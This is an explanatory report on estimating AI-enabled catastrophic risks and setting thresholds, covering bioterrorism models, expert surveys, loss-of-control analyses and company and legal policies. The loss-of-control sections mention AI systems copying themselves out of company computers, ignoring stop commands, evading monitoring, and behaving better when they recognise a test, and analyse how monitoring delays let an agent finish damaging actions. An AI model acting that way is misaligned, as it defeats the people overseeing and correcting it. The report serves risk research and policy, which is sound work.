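Testing the estimates of AI's effect is harder. Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the annual totals don't change. That would catch a huge error, but annual totals also change for other reasons. For instance, ransom payments fell by about 36% in 2024, even as AI models improved. Investigators would learn more by recording whether attackers used AI, and for which stages of the attack. Since skilled groups may adopt AI first, the fairest comparison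 would be between the same group's attacks before and after it adopted AI.

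## Biological weapons and loss of control: estimating with little or no history

Ransomware gangs attack thousands of victims a year, so modellers can check whether an estimate is roughly the right size. They have much less data on biological terrorism. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from such attacks between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has never happened.

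The absence of past events is still weak evidence that a risk is low. If something hasn't happened in *n* years and its annual probability has stayed the same, statisticians can rule out an annual probability above 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. Fifty years without a terrorist epidemic therefore make an annual risk above 6% implausible. But that record is compatible with both 1% and 0.001%, so experts have to use their judgment to narrow the range.

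### The 2025 epidemic survey

The survey in which most respondents expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030 had a more important question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents answered again for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, imagining that tests in early 2026 had revealed each one. These are some of the experts' medians:

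| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The safeguards were AI companies keeping their models' weights private and preventing "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, but the fall to 0.4% was from 1.25%, in a different scenario. On those figures, the safeguards removed about 90% of the increase. Some of that reduction may be unrelated to AI, because screening DNA orders would also stop attackers who don't use it.

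The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. When Parry and colleagues later asked a separate panel about a similar outbreak, the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

AI has since matched the virologists, so a regulator might conclude that the annual risk is now 1.5%. One reason to doubt this is that the estimate may include risk from later models. An expert who expects a milestone after 2030, but is asked to imagine that a model reached it by early 2026, may infer that AI is progressing much faster than she thought. She will then expect even stronger models by 2028 and raise her risk estimate partly because of them. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking her to compare two worlds with the same AI progress, one where the company releases the model and one where it never does.

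The other reason comes from estimates made after the milestone had passed. Parry and colleagues' panel gave a median of 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline. It also expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, the risk of an outbreak would only double. The earlier panel had predicted a fivefold increase in risk from a test score alone. The comparison is rough because the panels and questions differed somewhat, but it suggests that the earlier panel gave the test too much weight.

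Waiting won't soon show whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

### Multiplying actors, capability and intent

A survey of this kind produces a total without showing where it comes from. Righetti, who works at GovAI, built the total from parts. His model covers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who aren't acting for a state or an organisation, and it defines an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000 people. It has six factors:

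**expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share with the laboratory skills × share who wouldn't be stopped × share who would try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

(The report's summary tables label the third factor as the share who *would* be caught, but the calculation treats it as the share who get through.)

In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, and a panel of security specialists judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such increase, though it was too small to rule one out. Righetti's central values give roughly these numbers:

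| | Capable people, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Would try, per million per year | Attacks per year, baseline | Attacks per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 52,000 | 570,000 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
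| Total | 124,000 | 1.1 million | | 0.008 | 0.057 |

If an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, AI raises the annual risk from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's simulation, which draws each factor from a range, gives 0.15% and 1.0%. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, but graduates account for most of the risk with AI because there are so many more of them.

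The evidence for these factors varies in quality. University statistics give a fair idea of how many people have the right education, and the history of natural epidemics gives some idea of how many people might die. Evidence about intent is among the weakest. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, and got about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gave about 0.1. Some survey respondents gave estimates as high as 100, but he suspected they had misread the question. For biologists, he settled on 0.3, with a range from 0.03 to 3.

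Public records may also miss most attempts. They list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the USA this century, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was more than ten a year. Security agencies may be able to narrow the range using secret information.

Intent also affects the estimate of how much risk AI adds. Righetti assumes that more people will try if they know that AI makes success more likely, so he doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except biologists. Without the doubling, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about psychology that testing an AI model cannot check.

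Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. An AI model that helps people willing to work for a year may therefore make little difference to the total. To raise it much, the model would have to help people who give up early.

One factor, Righetti's 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, is hard for outsiders to assess because it draws heavily on private conversations and he withholds details that could help an attacker. Answers to a related survey question fell into two clusters, one high and one low. A workshop with similarly sensitive evidence could show it to a few reviewers with security clearance and publish whether they accept the estimate.

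### What the reviewers' agreement is worth

Righetti asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters to spend about five hours reviewing a draft and entering their own numbers. Their median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own result. They had already read his estimates and reasoning, so this agreement supports his result less than independent estimates would. Some of their individual 90% ranges didn't overlap.

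The specialists' medians are also hard to interpret together. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but that of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median can come from a different person, so the medians together may not match anyone's view. Publishing each person's complete set of answers avoids this problem.

Righetti's headline result is that AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are the medians of his simulated results, but an official comparing costs and benefits needs the means. The baseline results have a 90% range from 146 to 35,000 deaths. If they follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for products of uncertain factors, their mean is about 8,000. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives nearly 60,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, without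 any change to Righetti's assumptions.

All these figures leave out organised groups and states, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities. However, the estimates for lone wolves could be too high.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of how AI changes the risk of chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks. The consortium described in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* has promised the AI Office threat models for all of these risks, but none is public yet.

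Older estimates that ignore AI show how widely experts can disagree. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon within five years at 50%. A 2006 model of nuclear terrorism by Matthew Bunn of Harvard gave a 29% chance of an attack per decade, using illustrative inputs. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome and gave it a 50% chance of overcoming each, so its chance of success would be about one in a million. If 100 such groups tried, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about one in 10,000.

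Bunn and Mueller both multiplied probabilities, but Mueller's chain was much longer. A group that can overcome the first ten obstacles is probably unusually competent, so its chance of overcoming the eleventh should be well above 50%. Bunn's result, though, depends on how many groups would make a serious attempt, which is as hard to estimate as the number of people who want to start an epidemic.

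Terrorists also react to defences. In 2008 the US National Academies criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism model for assigning probabilities to terrorists' choices as if those choices were equipment failures. If a government secures one target, an attacker may switch to another, so the risk falls by less than the model predicts. A panel estimating the effect of a safeguard should ask what attackers would do instead.

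### When the AI system is the actor

Experts on biological risk agree on what an epidemic is, but *loss of control* has several meanings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) shows how definitions differ. The EU's Code of Practice covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report has a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes might count under the first definition but not the second. Two experts using different definitions could therefore put the risk for next year at 90% and 0.1% while agreeing on the facts.

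Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual. In some scenarios, an AI system copies itself out of a company's computers within hours. In others, people come to depend on AI over many years until they can't realistically overrule it. A question about "an incident in 2027" would leave out the gradual version. Researchers also disagree about whether losing control is a harm in itself or a hazard that may lead to one, and the answer determines where the scenario should end.

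The distinction between baseline and uplift also stops being useful for loss of control, because the risk of losing control of AI is zero without AI, so the uplift is the whole risk. Organisers can't first test their risk model on a world without AI, as SaferAI partly could with ransomware. They can still compare two versions of the same deployment, for example with and without a human approving each change to a company's software.

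In a misuse scenario, estimates of people's intent can draw on some history of what people have tried to do. In a loss-of-control scenario, the nearest equivalent to intent is the AI system's *propensity* to act against its instructions. Researchers can place a system in a simulated situation and count how often it misbehaves. But the system may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would, and a new version may have different tendencies.

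### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put a number on loss of control is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
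|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making such AI without unintended power-seeking is much harder than making a flawed version that is still tempting to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
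| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, for example from 40% to 46%, would double the product to 10%, and few people could explain why they chose 40% instead of 46%.

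Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the report, and the reviewers' own estimates hardly narrowed the range. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, put it at 77% or more. These estimates differ by a factor of almost four million. Carlsmith's original estimate, by comparison, was a factor of 20 below certainty. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were much closer to each other, at 20% and 0.12%.

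### Do chains of premises understate risk?

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. When an argument has many steps, people tend to give each one a moderate probability, so the product is low almost regardless of the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

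These estimates can go wrong in three ways. People may forget that success at one stage makes the next more likely, as in the five-step attack described earlier. They may hesitate to say 95% even when a premise is nearly certain. The chain may also cover only one route to harm. For example, Carlsmith's premises leave out a gradual loss of control in which no AI system seeks power, so they can't give the total risk from AI.

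Carlsmith asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, so the fault lies with people who estimate each premise separately. But this mistake is common, so the method still needs a safeguard against it.

A better reply is that splitting an outcome into many required steps can also make safety look unlikely. Suppose a good outcome requires developers to notice the problem, find a solution, pay for it, persuade their competitors to use it, and keep it working. If each step had an 80% chance, they would manage all five only 33% of the time. If any failure led to catastrophe, and the AI had a 52% chance of being built (Carlsmith's first two premises combined), the risk would be 35%. The same person could find both this list and Carlsmith's reasonable, and get 35% from one and 5% from the other.

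The detailed story in the premises may also push estimates up, as detailed scenarios did in experiments on the conjunction fallacy. So the objection is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher.

To check how much the form of the question affects the estimates, organisers can have half the panel estimate the steps to a catastrophe and the other half the steps to a good outcome, and ask everyone for a direct estimate. If the three results are 5%, 35% and 10%, the organisers should publish all three, because the differences show the size of that effect. They can also stop after each premise and ask what the panel would learn about the later ones if it were true.

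### A map of the argument

Carlsmith's chain assumes that people can agree on the premises and argue about the numbers. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) started from disagreement about the premises themselves and tried to show how the main claims in debates about AI risk depend on each other. Its members published a series of essays in 2021 and a summary report in 2022.

The result is a large diagram in which each box holds a question or hypothesis. Some boxes cover how soon AI might reach human level and whether progress will then be sudden. Others cover whether training could give a system goals that its developers didn't intend, and whether the developers would notice in time. Arrows show which answers affect which others. Two experts who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can trace the arrows back, and may find that they agree about training and differ only on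 whether progress will be sudden. In a single chain of premises, by contrast, sudden progress might affect three steps without appearing in any of them.

The project used software that could combine probabilities for each box in the diagram into an overall estimate, but the 2022 report presents the structure of the debate instead of giving one. Assigning all the probabilities would be a huge task for an expert panel, and few people know enough about both computing trends and the inner workings of neural networks to cover the whole diagram.

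Before asking for any numbers, workshop organisers could show the experts a small version of such a map. Each expert would mark the two or three boxes that would most change their overall view if answered differently. If everyone marks the same boxes, a risk model built around them might work. If the experts want to add or remove boxes, they don't yet share a structure, and the organisers should delay the estimates.

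### Looking for faults in the control system

Engineers would normally use a fault tree. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew one in 2017 for catastrophes caused by superintelligent AI, mainly to find points where people could intervene. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues decided against using fault trees, event trees or bow-tie diagrams. These diagrams trace an accident to parts that fail, but people can lose control of an AI system even when every part works as intended. The diagrams also tend to need a clear first event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

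They also rejected the kind of step-by-step model that SaferAI built for cyberattacks. Unlike cybersecurity, which has an agreed catalogue of attackers' tactics and decades of records, loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes. Tests of AI systems' propensities are also too immature to provide reliable inputs. A commenter defending SaferAI's approach under the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* agreed that loss of control was very different from the nuclear case, but was less sure that cyber risk was.

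Carlucci and colleagues instead studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They worked from public documents about several companies and combined three methods. With the first, they checked whether the published safety rules assign responsibility for each decision. They found, for example, that the rules named somebody who could expand an AI system's deployment but did not name anyone who could cut it back. The companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

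The second method, STPA, looks for commands that are missing, wrong or badly timed. One finding was that the safety team could correctly decide to shut an agent down but act too late, because a warning had waited in a queue or the decision needed approval.

The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find problems that build up from normal variation. For example, over several months, managers may grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions, drop alerts that never seem to find anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each decision is sensible by itself, but together they act as a common cause that weakens all the safeguards at once.

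These findings don't include probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues also chose not to rank them, because estimates made from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They add that other analysts would probably find different hazards, and that a language model suggested some of their candidates. The third method also assumes that everyone is trying to do their job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring, which is the case that worries Carlsmith most.

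Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues used STPA more generally, listing how AI could make each part of a simple control loop fail, from the controller's decisions to the sensors that report back. They then applied the list to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents or systems that improve themselves, and they leave open whether it would work for AI that is more capable than people. For now, STPA is most useful for the systems that companies already run.

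A loss-of-control scenario can still lead to numbers. Suppose the monitoring software takes 30 minutes to flag a dangerous action and a person needs another 15 to stop the agent. The agent will finish any damaging action that takes less than 45 minutes, however accurate the software is. The organisers can ask what share of damaging actions would take less than 45 minutes, and the company's engineers could answer from logs and staged exercises. This is far easier than estimating the chance of losing control, and it shows how much faster the response needs to be.

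### Measuring warning signs and remedies

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores each AI model on behaviour that might precede a loss of control, rather than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It then tests the score against simulated failures. The test covers 13 models, with five scenarios for each type of risk. Each scenario has 20 variants that differ only in surface details, and a model's failure rate is the share of variants in which it fails.

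A score that predicts these failures would help a company decide which of its models needs the closest supervision. It wouldn't give the probability of a real loss of control, because the researchers chose the scenarios to make failures possible and nobody knows how often such situations arise. Twenty variants are also too few to measure rare failures, since a model that passes all 20 could still fail in up to about 14% of similar cases.

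The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list signs that would appear before an attack and watch for them. The method doesn't require a probability estimate, but somebody still has to decide how many signs justify action. That is hard for an event nobody has ever seen, because it isn't known which signs come first or how often they are false alarms.

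Experts can also judge remedies instead of risks. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in a three-round Delphi study and had limited optimism that the measures were feasible. Such a panel can help a government choose between measures even if its members disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but it can't establish whether the best measure is worth its cost.

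Experts don't have to agree on a route to catastrophe when they are surveyed directly about outcomes, as in the 272-expert Delphi by Saeri and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that covered several kinds of harm under specific scenarios for AI progress. Comparing a person's answers for slow and fast progress roughly shows how much of the risk they attribute to speed. Neither survey shows which step in a scenario a safeguard should block.

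### When a number is defensible

Panels on biological weapons mostly disagree about inputs. Righetti's reviewers accepted his six factors, and their overall judgements were usually close to what the formula gave them. They disagreed about how many people would attempt an attack and whether it would spread. A range is defensible here if it is as wide as the evidence requires. Righetti's baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a 70-fold difference, so quoting "0.15%" alone would be misleading.

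Estimates of how much AI multiplies a risk are often more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. If all of Righetti's figures for intent were ten times too high, the baseline risk would fall from 0.15% to 0.015% and the risk with AI from 1.0% to 0.1%, but AI would still make an epidemic about seven times as likely. Similarly, a panel can rank safeguards with some confidence even if it has little idea of the total risk, as long as neither safeguard changes how many people try. An error in the number of attackers then changes both results by the same proportion.

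Rating scales are a common compromise. Touzet and colleagues describe how the UK's National Risk Register places threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. A grid helps when an estimate fits in one box. The register assesses malicious threats over two years, and over that period Righetti's baseline range would span three of the five likelihood levels, so putting it in one box would hide the uncertainty.

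Experts disagree about the structure of loss-of-control models as well as the inputs, and Jackson and colleagues find both kinds of disagreement in research on catastrophic AI risk generally. A range wide enough to include both Thorstad's and Soares's estimates rules out almost nothing. It is more honest to publish two or three separate models, each with its own estimate, and say what evidence would favour one over another. For the system inside a particular company, a qualitative scenario with measurable weak points, such as the 45-minute delay, is easier to defend than any overall probability.

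Officials sometimes need to know only whether a risk exceeds a certain level. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Carlsmith's later estimate is above 5%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12%, so the true risk would have to be about 40 times their estimate to reach 5%.

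## Turning risk estimates into thresholds

A company deciding whether to release an AI model has test results, but a government cares about harm. To connect the two, organisers set the highest risk they will accept and ask a panel to estimate the risk at several levels of AI ability. They then draw a line through the estimates and find the ability level at which the line crosses the limit.

### Reading a threshold off a curve

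The wet-lab forecasting study has the numbers to show how this works. Once their forecasters knew how few beginners had succeeded in the laboratory, Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models. The forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, for different results:

| Beginners with AI who complete the core tasks | Median outbreak risk |
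|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Suppose a regulator will accept a risk of up to 1%. (This limit is only an illustration.) The threshold lies between 25% and 50% success, and a straight line between those two points gives:

**25% + 25% × (1.0 − 0.7) / (1.3 − 0.7) = 37.5%**

If a new trial found a success rate above 37.5%, the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. The median forecaster expected a rate of 11% in 2030, so reaching that threshold could be years away.

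If the panel's estimates were twice as high, the threshold would be 15%, and a quarter of the forecasters expected a success rate at least that high in 2030. If the estimates were half as high, the line wouldn't reach 1% even at 50% success, and extending it would put the threshold at about 79%. Doubling or halving is a small change given how widely the panel's first estimates of the outbreak risk varied.

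How organisers summarise the answers matters just as much. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 1% or more even if AI did not improve. A cautious regulator who used the upper quartile would therefore have had to act immediately. The answers were closer together in the second survey, so its upper quartile would probably give a less drastic result.

The mean could have a similar effect. The five invented experts whose answers ranged from 0.01% to 10% had a median of 0.3%, the same as the bottom of this curve, but a mean of 2.3%. Their panel would be well under the 1% limit if the regulator used the median, but at more than twice the limit if it used the mean. The regulator should therefore announce the summary rule together with the limit.

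The outbreaks Parry and colleagues consider include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so the regulator must also decide whether to limit the total risk or only the uplift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a limit on uplift that caps the rise in a harm's likelihood at a set number of percentage points. If the regulator allowed a rise of 0.5 points above the 0.3%, the threshold would be about 29% success.

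Finally, the trial is imprecise. If 29 out of 77 beginners with AI succeeded, the measured rate would be just over 37.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 49%. To be reasonably sure of staying below the threshold, a company would have to act at about 27%, or 21 successes. It also couldn't run an eight-week trial before every release, so it would need a quicker test and an estimate of how scores on that test relate to success in the laboratory, which would add another source of error.

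### What companies use now

No leading AI company appears to have published a threshold it derived this way. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, August 2025) found it still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all use threat models, which are accounts of how someone could do harm with an AI system or how the system could do harm itself. The companies describe most of their thresholds in words, and the table gives one example from each. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other three are cyber thresholds that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

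| Company and date of policy | The AI can... | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automate entire cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help enough with major cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
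| Meta, July 2025 | Cheaply find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find | One month |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't give an amount. Meta started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities those outcomes would require, as in fault tree analysis.

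Anthropic uses numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, its own specialists assess the risks for a report that its executives approve. The policy doesn't require a panel to make separate, recorded estimates.

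A 2023 draft of OpenAI's policy suggested a numerical cyber threshold, treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open up new routes and also needs safeguards during development. For cyberattacks, a model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

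OpenAI has already assessed a model against that threshold. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, based on several days of tests and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, since the company doesn't have to wait for proof. It is also vague, because it could describe a 1% or a 60% chance that the model has the ability.

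Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant" in these policies, because a company can interpret them more loosely as its models improve. They also warn against comparing a new model only with earlier AI models. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the previous one. After eight releases, the risk could have more than doubled, although every model passed.

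A threshold also has to lead to some action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do by itself from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, the world could become less safe. That may be true, but under this policy an expert panel could place the threshold perfectly and still not change what the company does.

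### Legal definitions and pooled forecasts

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on open problems, describe the law as part of a move towards measurable limits.

These figures define how severe the harm must be, but the law sets no minimum probability. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, so two companies could disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance counts. The law also lets companies choose their own capability thresholds. The outbreak in the forecasting study involves 2,000 times as many deaths as the law requires for a catastrophe, so a panel's estimate for one would be no use for the other.

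A company can end up with several definitions of "catastrophic risk" at once. Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense in its main policy and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU, likewise allows for a different definition in the company's safety policy.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company sets its own risk thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and they may take account of forecasts made jointly with other companies. The signatories have discussed making joint forecasts, but none appears to be public.

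Pooling companies' forecasts could help if one company is too optimistic about its next model and another too pessimistic. An anonymous Delphi process would let them do this without revealing their plans. But all the companies would benefit from lighter regulation, so their forecasts may be biased in the same direction. A pooled forecast also only predicts when models will cross a threshold, so someone still has to set the threshold.

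### One in a billion flight hours

People who want numerical limits for AI often point to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from safely flying on and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure per 114,155 years of continuous flight.

Aviation regulators derived their limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. They decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

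Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, but engineers can test its parts. If each of three independent systems fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Airlines then fly tens of millions of hours a year, and investigators examine the crashes, so regulators have good data on both the parts and the whole aircraft and can find out if the calculations were badly wrong.

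Risk calculations depend on assumptions about how people will act. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly recognise and counter a fault in the flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

An article on the OECD's AI website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against relying on the analogy. It reports that participants in discussions stressed how hard it would be to set similar limits for frontier AI. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and developers may replace it within months. The chance of an attack also depends on people who change their plans when defences improve. A numerical limit would be easiest to check for ransomware, which is common enough to leave a record of past attacks.

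### The dispute over numerical limits

One objection to numerical thresholds is that they look more precise than they are. The "37.5%" in the example has three digits, yet modest changes in the estimates gave results as low as 15% and as high as 79%. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, accept that numerical estimates aren't necessarily more accurate than other kinds. They warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones.

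Koessler and colleagues think that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies define a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates would also inform the decisions, but not determine them. If the estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them a more direct role.

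In the example, a company would treat 15% to 79% as the plausible range. It would choose a threshold near the bottom, because a missed epidemic would be far worse than a delayed product, and explain its choice. It wouldn't need a new risk estimate each time it tested a model.

Murray and colleagues give a different reason for using numbers. People can learn more from a numerical prediction than from a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, because it is easier to tell when the numerical one is wrong. This argument is stronger for common harms than for epidemics, since even ten years without an epidemic would be weak evidence about the annual risk.

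Another objection is that experts may present a value judgement as a scientific finding. A 1% annual risk of an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,000 expected deaths a year. Virology can't establish whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on what AI offers in return and who benefits. Jackson and colleagues add that people can't opt out of most AI cyber risks, and that the people who control the technology are not the ones most exposed to those risks.

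Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers and public deliberation, while Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set it. A regulator has done this for nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. People could argue with that figure because the Commission had stated it openly. A policy that prohibits "unacceptable" risk also relies on a judgement about how much risk to accept, but the public can't see what that judgement is.

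The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. A company that wants to release a model can halve its risk estimates, which in the example would raise the threshold from 37.5% to 79%. Few outsiders could show that the lower estimates were wrong. Vague wording gives a company even more freedom, so this isn't a reason to prefer words over numbers, but a precise number could make a biased estimate more persuasive. The best protection is the division of work that Touzet and colleagues describe, in which independent experts audit the estimates and the regulator sets the limit beforehand.

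Some rules don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation, nuclear power and finance, combine risk estimates with fixed requirements. For example, airliners must be designed so that no single failure can bring one down, however unlikely that failure is. An AI company could similarly require that no single employee be able to copy a model or switch off its safeguards. Inspectors could check this without estimating how often employees try. It is much harder to guarantee how the model itself will behave, because nobody fully understands how it works.

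### A threshold that moves with the defences

A fixed capability threshold does not adjust to changes in the rest of the world. If DNA sellers started screening every order, a 37.5% success rate in the laboratory would be less dangerous. Jackson and colleagues propose putting the limit on the output of a Bayesian network instead. The network would combine evidence about AI models, attackers and defences, and estimate the probability that the overall risk is "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable".

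Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They identify factors that would make it worse, such as more convincing messages, better targeting and automation, and factors that would reduce it, such as email filters and staff training. They sketch a small network leading to whether an employee opens a malicious email, but don't propose a numerical limit.

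A simpler version with invented numbers shows how such a limit would work. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance that phishing losses double next year below 15%. A panel estimates that chance for four situations:

| | AI messages are as persuasive as an expert's | AI messages are less persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Filters keep up | 10% | 2% |
| Filters fall behind | 40% | 10% |

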